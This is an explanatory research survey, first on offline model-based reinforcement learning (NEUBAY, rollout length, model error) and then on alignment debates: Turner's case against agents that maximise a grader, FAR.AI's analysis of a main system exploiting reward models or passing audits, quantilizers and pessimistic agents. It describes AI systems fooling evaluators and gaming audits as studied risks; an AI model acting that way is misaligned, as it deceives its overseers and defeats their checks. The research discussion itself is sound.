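This example favours the Bayesian agent because a bad pull does little harm. If arm 1 could break the machine, or if it stood for an untested drug, the agent might not survive its five trials or be able to undo their effects. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings where the agent can adapt during deployment, and say users can restore penalties where safety is critical.

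### Why longer rollouts can reduce overestimation

Removing the penalty brings back the problem of overrated values, and NEUBAY deals with it by imagining much further ahead. Over a rollout of H steps, the estimated value of the first action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × (the critic's value at the end).

The rewards in a rollout's estimated return come from the world model, and only the last term comes from the critic. If the critic overrates the final state by 10 and γ is 0.99, the estimated return is too high by 9.5 for a rollout of 5 steps, 5.3 for 64 steps and 0.06 for 512 steps. A longer rollout therefore depends less on the critic and more on the model.

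Janner and colleagues found that MBPO failed to learn on Hopper with rollouts of 500 steps. NEUBAY makes long rollouts usable in two main ways. First, it rescales the features inside the world model (*layer normalisation*), which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In one HalfCheetah test, predictions without this rescaling diverged after about ten steps. Second, it ends a rollout when the disagreement among its 100 models exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. So NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide how far to trust the model, but it doesn't subtract anything from the reward.

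On 21 of the 23 datasets with 1,000-step tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. The next table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time. The AntMaze column covers the four datasets on which NEUBAY scored above zero.

| Version of NEUBAY | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| Rollouts end at the 99th percentile of recorded disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
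| Rollouts end at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 32.7 |
| Small uncertainty penalty (0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| Large uncertainty penalty (5.0) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 1.3 |

On the locomotion tasks, ending rollouts earlier made performance much worse, and the critic's value estimates rose far above the returns the policies earned. Shorter rollouts should have helped if model errors were the main danger, so this result agrees with the edge-of-reach account. In one respect it is stronger evidence than the swap to true dynamics, because it used a learned world model, as one would in practice.

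The last row suggests that the bandit example doesn't explain the locomotion results. A policy without memory can't adapt to what it discovers during an episode. It still did almost as well as a policy with memory on D4RL and slightly better on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data, but memory was essential in AntMaze.

### How well does NEUBAY perform?

Ni and colleagues describe NEUBAY as on par with leading conservative methods over 33 datasets. It had the best average score on 7 of them, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. But its average was behind the best competitor in all four groups of tasks. (For the last two groups, the comparison is with other methods that use a world model.)

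| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

"On par" is a fair description of the results for the first group, but it overstates them for the rest, especially AntMaze. The method was among the top methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor recorded behaviour and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage.

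The penalty also had large effects on individual datasets that the averages don't show. Adding the penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data, and from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper's random data. The two datasets needed different penalty strengths. As is common in this field, the researchers chose some settings for each dataset by testing finished policies in the real environment, so an engineer with only the recordings couldn't tell whether a new dataset needed a penalty.

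### Where the model was at fault

Neither challenge applies to every planner. Planners that search for a route to a goal image have no critic, so their failures can't come from untrained values. On the Wall task, correcting the faulty position labels in the model's training data doubled the same planner's success rate.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) measured the model's contribution in a much larger environment, a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. The policy trained only inside a learned world model, on imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps, then played real games against the game's built-in opponent.

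The first model predicted the right number of fallen towers on the games used to train it, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's own games. On those games, its predictions of hero and tower health after 200 steps were worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Kieto then kept retraining the model on the policy's latest real games, which brought the predicted number of fallen towers to within 16% of the real number. With the policy's training recipe held fixed, using the retrained model raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

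That gain is clearly due to the model, but other changes mattered too. During this retraining, the policy's win rate rose from 33.7% to 70.2%, counting only games from the side of the map where anyone wins. Before the last changes, real performance had repeatedly collapsed within a few updates as the policy learned to avoid fights. A penalty for moving away from the policy with the best real results so far prevented the collapse. Kieto's experiment therefore supports both the usual diagnosis of model error and a form of caution, though the penalty relied on thousands of real games that an offline agent wouldn't have.

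Model error is sometimes only part of the cause. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran MBPO on 15 robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. On six of them it never improved on a random policy, although the same algorithm without imagined data learned normally. The model's errors were large on these six, and on the two hopper tasks they were larger than the quantities it was predicting, which is worse than always predicting zero. With a perfect model, MBPO did better on some of the tasks, but on four of the six it still didn't consistently beat the version without imagined data.

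### Experiments that would separate the causes

When a planner lowers its predicted cost but fails the task, model error isn't necessarily the cause. In one scene from *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a planner completed the task after four updates to its plan, with a predicted cost of 19.7. With eight or twelve updates, it lowered the predicted cost to 10.3 but failed. The paper lists inaccurate predictions as a possible cause, along with a poor measure of distance, contact or horizon effects, unsupported actions and the planner's later decisions.

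For agents that use both a world model and a critic, several experiments give different results depending on the cause.

| Change | If model errors are to blame | If untrained values are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Use the true dynamics | The policy recovers | It still fails |
| Correct the values where rollouts end | It still fails | The policy recovers |
| Lengthen the rollouts | Performance falls | Performance rises |
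| Retrain the model on the policy's own data | Performance rises | Little changes |

On the D4RL locomotion tasks, the first and third experiments both suggest that untrained values are the main cause. In Kieto's game, the fourth suggests that the model is the cause. Sims and colleagues ran the second only in their simple task, but it should be possible in any simulator by running the policy from the last state of a rollout and using the measured return as the target.

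A variation on the first experiment would remove its main weakness by generating rollouts with the true dynamics while still applying the penalty calculated from the learned ensemble. There would then be no model errors to guard against, so if the scores recovered, the penalty must have been helping in some other way.

A planner without a critic can fail because its search is weak or because its model overrates bad plans. Jia and colleagues distinguished these causes by scoring a known solution, then checked the result by running all 900 recorded plans for each PushT task in the simulator. Only three of the 20 failures had a recorded plan that succeeded, so even a perfect choice among the plans would have rescued only those three. They were the same three failures that the known-solution test had attributed to the model.

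The main cause of failure can change even for one model on one task. When Jia and colleagues placed the PushT goal twice as far away, about half of DINO-WM's failures became cases where the model overrated a bad plan.

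## Should an advanced AI be built to maximise a learned evaluation?

A simulated robot fails its task when its planner overrates a route through a wall. The same mistake could do much more harm in an AI system that plans for a company or a laboratory. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argued in 2022 against building such a system to look for the plan with the highest grade.

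### Turner's argument

Suppose an engineer wants an AI system to produce as many diamonds as possible. One part of it, the *actor*, proposes plans. Another part, the *grader*, estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield. The actor's only aim is a high grade. Turner's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The grader makes mistakes, and some of them are overestimates.
2. The actor looks for the highest grade, so it will prefer a plan that fools the grader to one that makes diamonds whenever the first gets a higher grade.
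3. A plan can be any long sequence of actions, and among so many plans some will fool almost any grader.
4. A smarter grader doesn't solve this, because the actor can work out how the grader judges plans and aim at its weak points.

Turner concludes that engineers should avoid such designs instead of patching them. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

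The third step of Turner's argument depends on rare errors that are far larger than the typical one, such as when a plan contains a message that persuades a human grader to give it full marks. A large number of plans is not enough. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ plans to choose from, but if the grader's errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest would average no more than √(2 ln 10¹⁰⁰), or about 21, times the typical error. That might be tolerable if the best plans were much better than the rest.

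Turner accepts some exceptions. The problem is mild if the agent has only a few actions to choose from. An agent also can't exploit errors in a grader that gives 1 to a single plan the programmer wrote out and 0 to everything else, but this requires the programmer to know the plan already.

The argument is about how a finished agent makes decisions, and Turner doesn't object to using a grader in training. A language model trained against a reward model may have learned some bad habits from the reward model's errors, and still not search for high scores when it answers a question.

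### Aiming at grades or at results

Turner explains the alternative with a story about a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She could make him care about what she would *evaluate* as hard work, or about working hard. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and so rates plans slightly higher if they involve time near the gym. The first boy will discover this as he gets smarter, and later he will discover much larger flaws in her judgement, while the second boy has no reason to look for them.

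The second boy still evaluates plans. Turner compares him to someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun. That person uses an evaluation to choose, but his goal is to have fun.

Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, adds that a smart agent of this kind would protect its own judgement. If it cares about diamonds and can predict where a line of thought will lead, it can predict that searching for plans that trick it will produce fewer diamonds, so it would look for better ways to make diamonds instead.

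The essay includes a rough program for such an agent. The program draws five possible changes to its current plan, adopts a change that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no further improvement. By itself, that loop is a local search for a high prediction. On the Wall task, searches of that kind found working plans and then replaced them with failing ones. Protection would have to come from the agent's ability to foresee which searches will mislead it, and the program doesn't specify how that would work. Turner has also said he is still somewhat confused about how to define the distinction, so he relies on examples.

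### Does the problem come back in another form?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that somebody still has to get the right values into the agent, and that this can go wrong too. The mother's son might come to value difficult challenges, and so enrol in ever harder courses and get ever worse grades. An engineer might reward an agent for a plan that had produced only pictures of diamonds, and the agent would then pursue pictures with all its ability.

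Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Two students who care about school in slightly different ways will probably both learn a lot, whereas one badly overrated plan can ruin a design that searches for the highest-rated plan. This is a good answer for values that are slightly off, but Shah was worried about values directed at the wrong goal.

One of Turner's defenders pointed out that a grader can also differ from what the engineer wanted, so a design built around a grader has both Shah's problem and the problem of exploitation. Shah replied that two problems aren't necessarily worse than one, because their size matters, and that the grader design could still be safer if engineers can train a good grader much more reliably than they can instil good values.

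Another commenter thought that Turner had only hidden the conflict. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the programmer will see an exploit where the agent sees a brilliant new way to make diamonds. Turner replied to a similar objection that having different values isn't the same as searching for errors. A child who likes mocha isn't looking for drinks that a latte-drinking parent would misjudge. He granted that an AI that values paperclips would make terrible plans by human standards, but he considered that a separate problem from the optimizer's curse. The distinction matters to the people affected only if one of the problems is easier to prevent than the other.

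The same commenter suggested that the argument applies only to simple graders that never change, judge plans only by their consequences and face an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing, and added that he meant agents that optimise only or mainly for the grade. But he doesn't expect improving the grader along with the actor to help. He suspects that a human-level grader couldn't withstand a human-level actor, and sees no reason for this to change as both get smarter.

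Several people objected that any agent that compares plans has to evaluate them, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. Turner agrees that some of the curse is unavoidable, but argues that a small error is very different from the largest error in the whole space of plans. When someone asked whether the distinction still matters for an agent that considers a great many plans, he gave what is probably its clearest test, which is whether the agent would want to receive and carry out the plan with the highest grade of all. An agent that aims at grades would want only that plan, while one that aims at results wouldn't be keen to have it.

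A reply to Turner questions whether the second kind of agent would last. Suppose the hard-working boy moves to a tropical island, with no classes and a grandmother who never disciplines him. His old habits don't fit there, so to keep working he has to recognise hard work as one of his goals and plan for it explicitly. The commenter expects a very capable AI system to do this with all its values, then combine them into a single formula and maximise it. Errors in the formula would then matter again. Another commenter doubts this is likely, since few children who start out with values like "don't kill" drop them when they adopt a broad moral theory. Both sides argue only from human examples here, and it isn't clear how well these apply to AI systems.

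### What have experiments tested?

The experiments on planners, critics and reward models support the first two steps of Turner's argument, though some planners could still solve all or nearly all of the problems they had solved before.

The fourth step has some support from Go, where new attackers kept beating hardened versions of KataGo, although they could learn from the real results of games. There is also some evidence against a simple version of this step. Gao and colleagues found that a language model five times larger exploited a fixed reward model no more than the smaller one did.

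Turner's alternative has only indirect support. Agents that chose among a few actions from a policy trained on recorded behaviour tended to exploit their critics less than agents that searched every possible action. This fits his view that the harm depends on which plans an agent considers. However, engineers imposed those limits, and no agent narrowed its own search because it predicted that a wider one would mislead it.

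The rest of the argument concerns much more capable systems. The robots and game-playing programs in these experiments couldn't study how their evaluators worked or write a message to persuade a human judge, and their mistakes led only to lost games or failed episodes. It's hard to say from these results whether a capable agent would do more damage by exploiting its evaluator or would be better at noticing that the evaluator is wrong.

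### When does a system have a reason to exploit its helper?

Many plans for aligning AI use one model to train or check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) distinguishes the *main system*, which acts in the world, from the *helper* models that train or check it, and considers whether the main system could exploit a helper and whether it would have an incentive to. The ratings in the table are FAR.AI's subjective judgements.

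| How engineers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a reward model in reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| To help people judge the main system's work, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| As a model for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| As a base model that consults copies of itself, which the main system then imitates | High | Low | Medium |
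| As an auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system has a strong incentive to fool its helper when the helper's output is the training signal, because training then rewards any behaviour that fools the helper. Imitation creates little incentive to do this, but it also tends to level off at about human performance. A model that consults copies of itself is well able to fool them, because it can predict their weaknesses from its own, but it has a strong incentive to avoid questions they would get wrong.

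An auditing tool can influence the main system without training it, so it is less safe than it looks. If engineers abandon or adjust a training run whenever the tool raises an alarm, they end up selecting for systems that don't set it off. A system that knows about the audit and has long-term aims of its own might also try to pass it, although it would have few chances to practise.

In 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance they never would. Solving it required only that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI's later work on Go gives little reason to be more hopeful. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when the helper is exploitable, partly because fewer people were working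 on them.

### Quantilizers

One way to tolerate a faulty evaluator is to optimise its score less strongly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by the evaluator's score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

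A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if actions cause harm that the evaluator misses, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. If a person would take a disastrous shortcut once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000, however highly the evaluator scores it. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

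*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the trade-off. A language model can give one of three answers, and the learned reward is highest for the worst one.

| Answer | Base probability | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximiser always gives answer C. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples from the top-rated half of the probability, which is made up of C's 2% and 48% from A, so it gives C only 4% of the time (2/50).

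| q | Chance of answer C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

The best q depends on how common the overrated answers are, which the engineer usually won't know. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

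*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds only if the evaluator's mistakes are mainly overestimates. If the evaluator can also underrate actions without limit, large hidden benefits in some actions can cancel large hidden harms in others. The average over the base distribution then looks fine, but the top-rated fraction may contain mostly the harms. In that case, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

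Carey also proved that a strategy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action with zero probability in the base distribution. With continuous actions, this means there is no guarantee for any method that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the data, as TD3+BC does.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, the evaluator rewarded a hopping body for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel far without falling. Quantilizers did better on all three tasks than reinforcement learning trained on the faulty score. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than pure imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the guarantee applied.

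Carey notes that other researchers had independently come up with the same idea for planning in a learned world model, where the faulty score is the predicted return.

How strong the guarantee is depends on the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a small calculated example in which the base model's true reward is 0.31. When the learned score overrated outputs that were rare in the base model, a method that could shift the probabilities only within set bounds reached a true reward of 0.60, while unrestricted optimisation peaked at about 0.67 and later fell to 0.40. But when the score overrated an output that was easy to reach from the base model, the bounded method's true reward dropped to 0.04, even though its learned score was 0.87. Picking the best of several samples also lowered the true reward.

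MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the limit gives almost no protection. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a powerful general-purpose model. In a discussion of a proposal for risk-averse AI systems published by Forethought, one of the proposal's authors calls quantilizers "a cool idea" but thinks it is an open problem how to train one.

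### Acting on the worst plausible model

The other option is to keep optimising but trust the evaluator less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a pessimistic correction to the learned reward in best-of-n sampling from language models. Its theory assumes that the true reward depends only on familiar features of an answer, and that the reward model's errors come entirely from unfamiliar ones. This assumption favours the pessimistic approach, because penalising unfamiliar features then removes errors without penalising anything that affects the true reward. The theory doesn't cover a reward model that has learned something false about ordinary answers.

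In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent for a much more general setting, where the same situation may never occur twice. The agent starts with a large set of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

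Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who might be a person. The agent regularly draws a plausible model of the world and a plausible model of the mentor. If the mentor's return in that world would exceed the agent's worst-case return by more than a random margin, the mentor picks the next action. The mentor also takes over if every option has a worst-case return of zero.

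Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of asking for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E (within a limit on how hard E is to compute), the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true world model. The number c compares this with the initial probability of a second model, which is identical to the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after that.

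The proof relies on this second model. Until E happens, both models fit every observation equally well, so no data can rule the second one out. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set, and the worst-case return of causing E is zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody needs to describe E in advance or be able to recognise it.

With w = 0.1 and c = 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.999999, and the formula gives no guarantee at β = 0.95. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period would help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

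The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent is also reluctant to be the first to do something useful. It doesn't protect against a harmful event that has already happened once. But the agent doesn't just copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

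Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's set of models includes the true world. This assumption is fairly safe if the set contains every world that a computer could simulate, but no real computer could run such an agent. A practical version would need a much smaller set, such as an ensemble of neural networks, which would almost certainly not include the true world.
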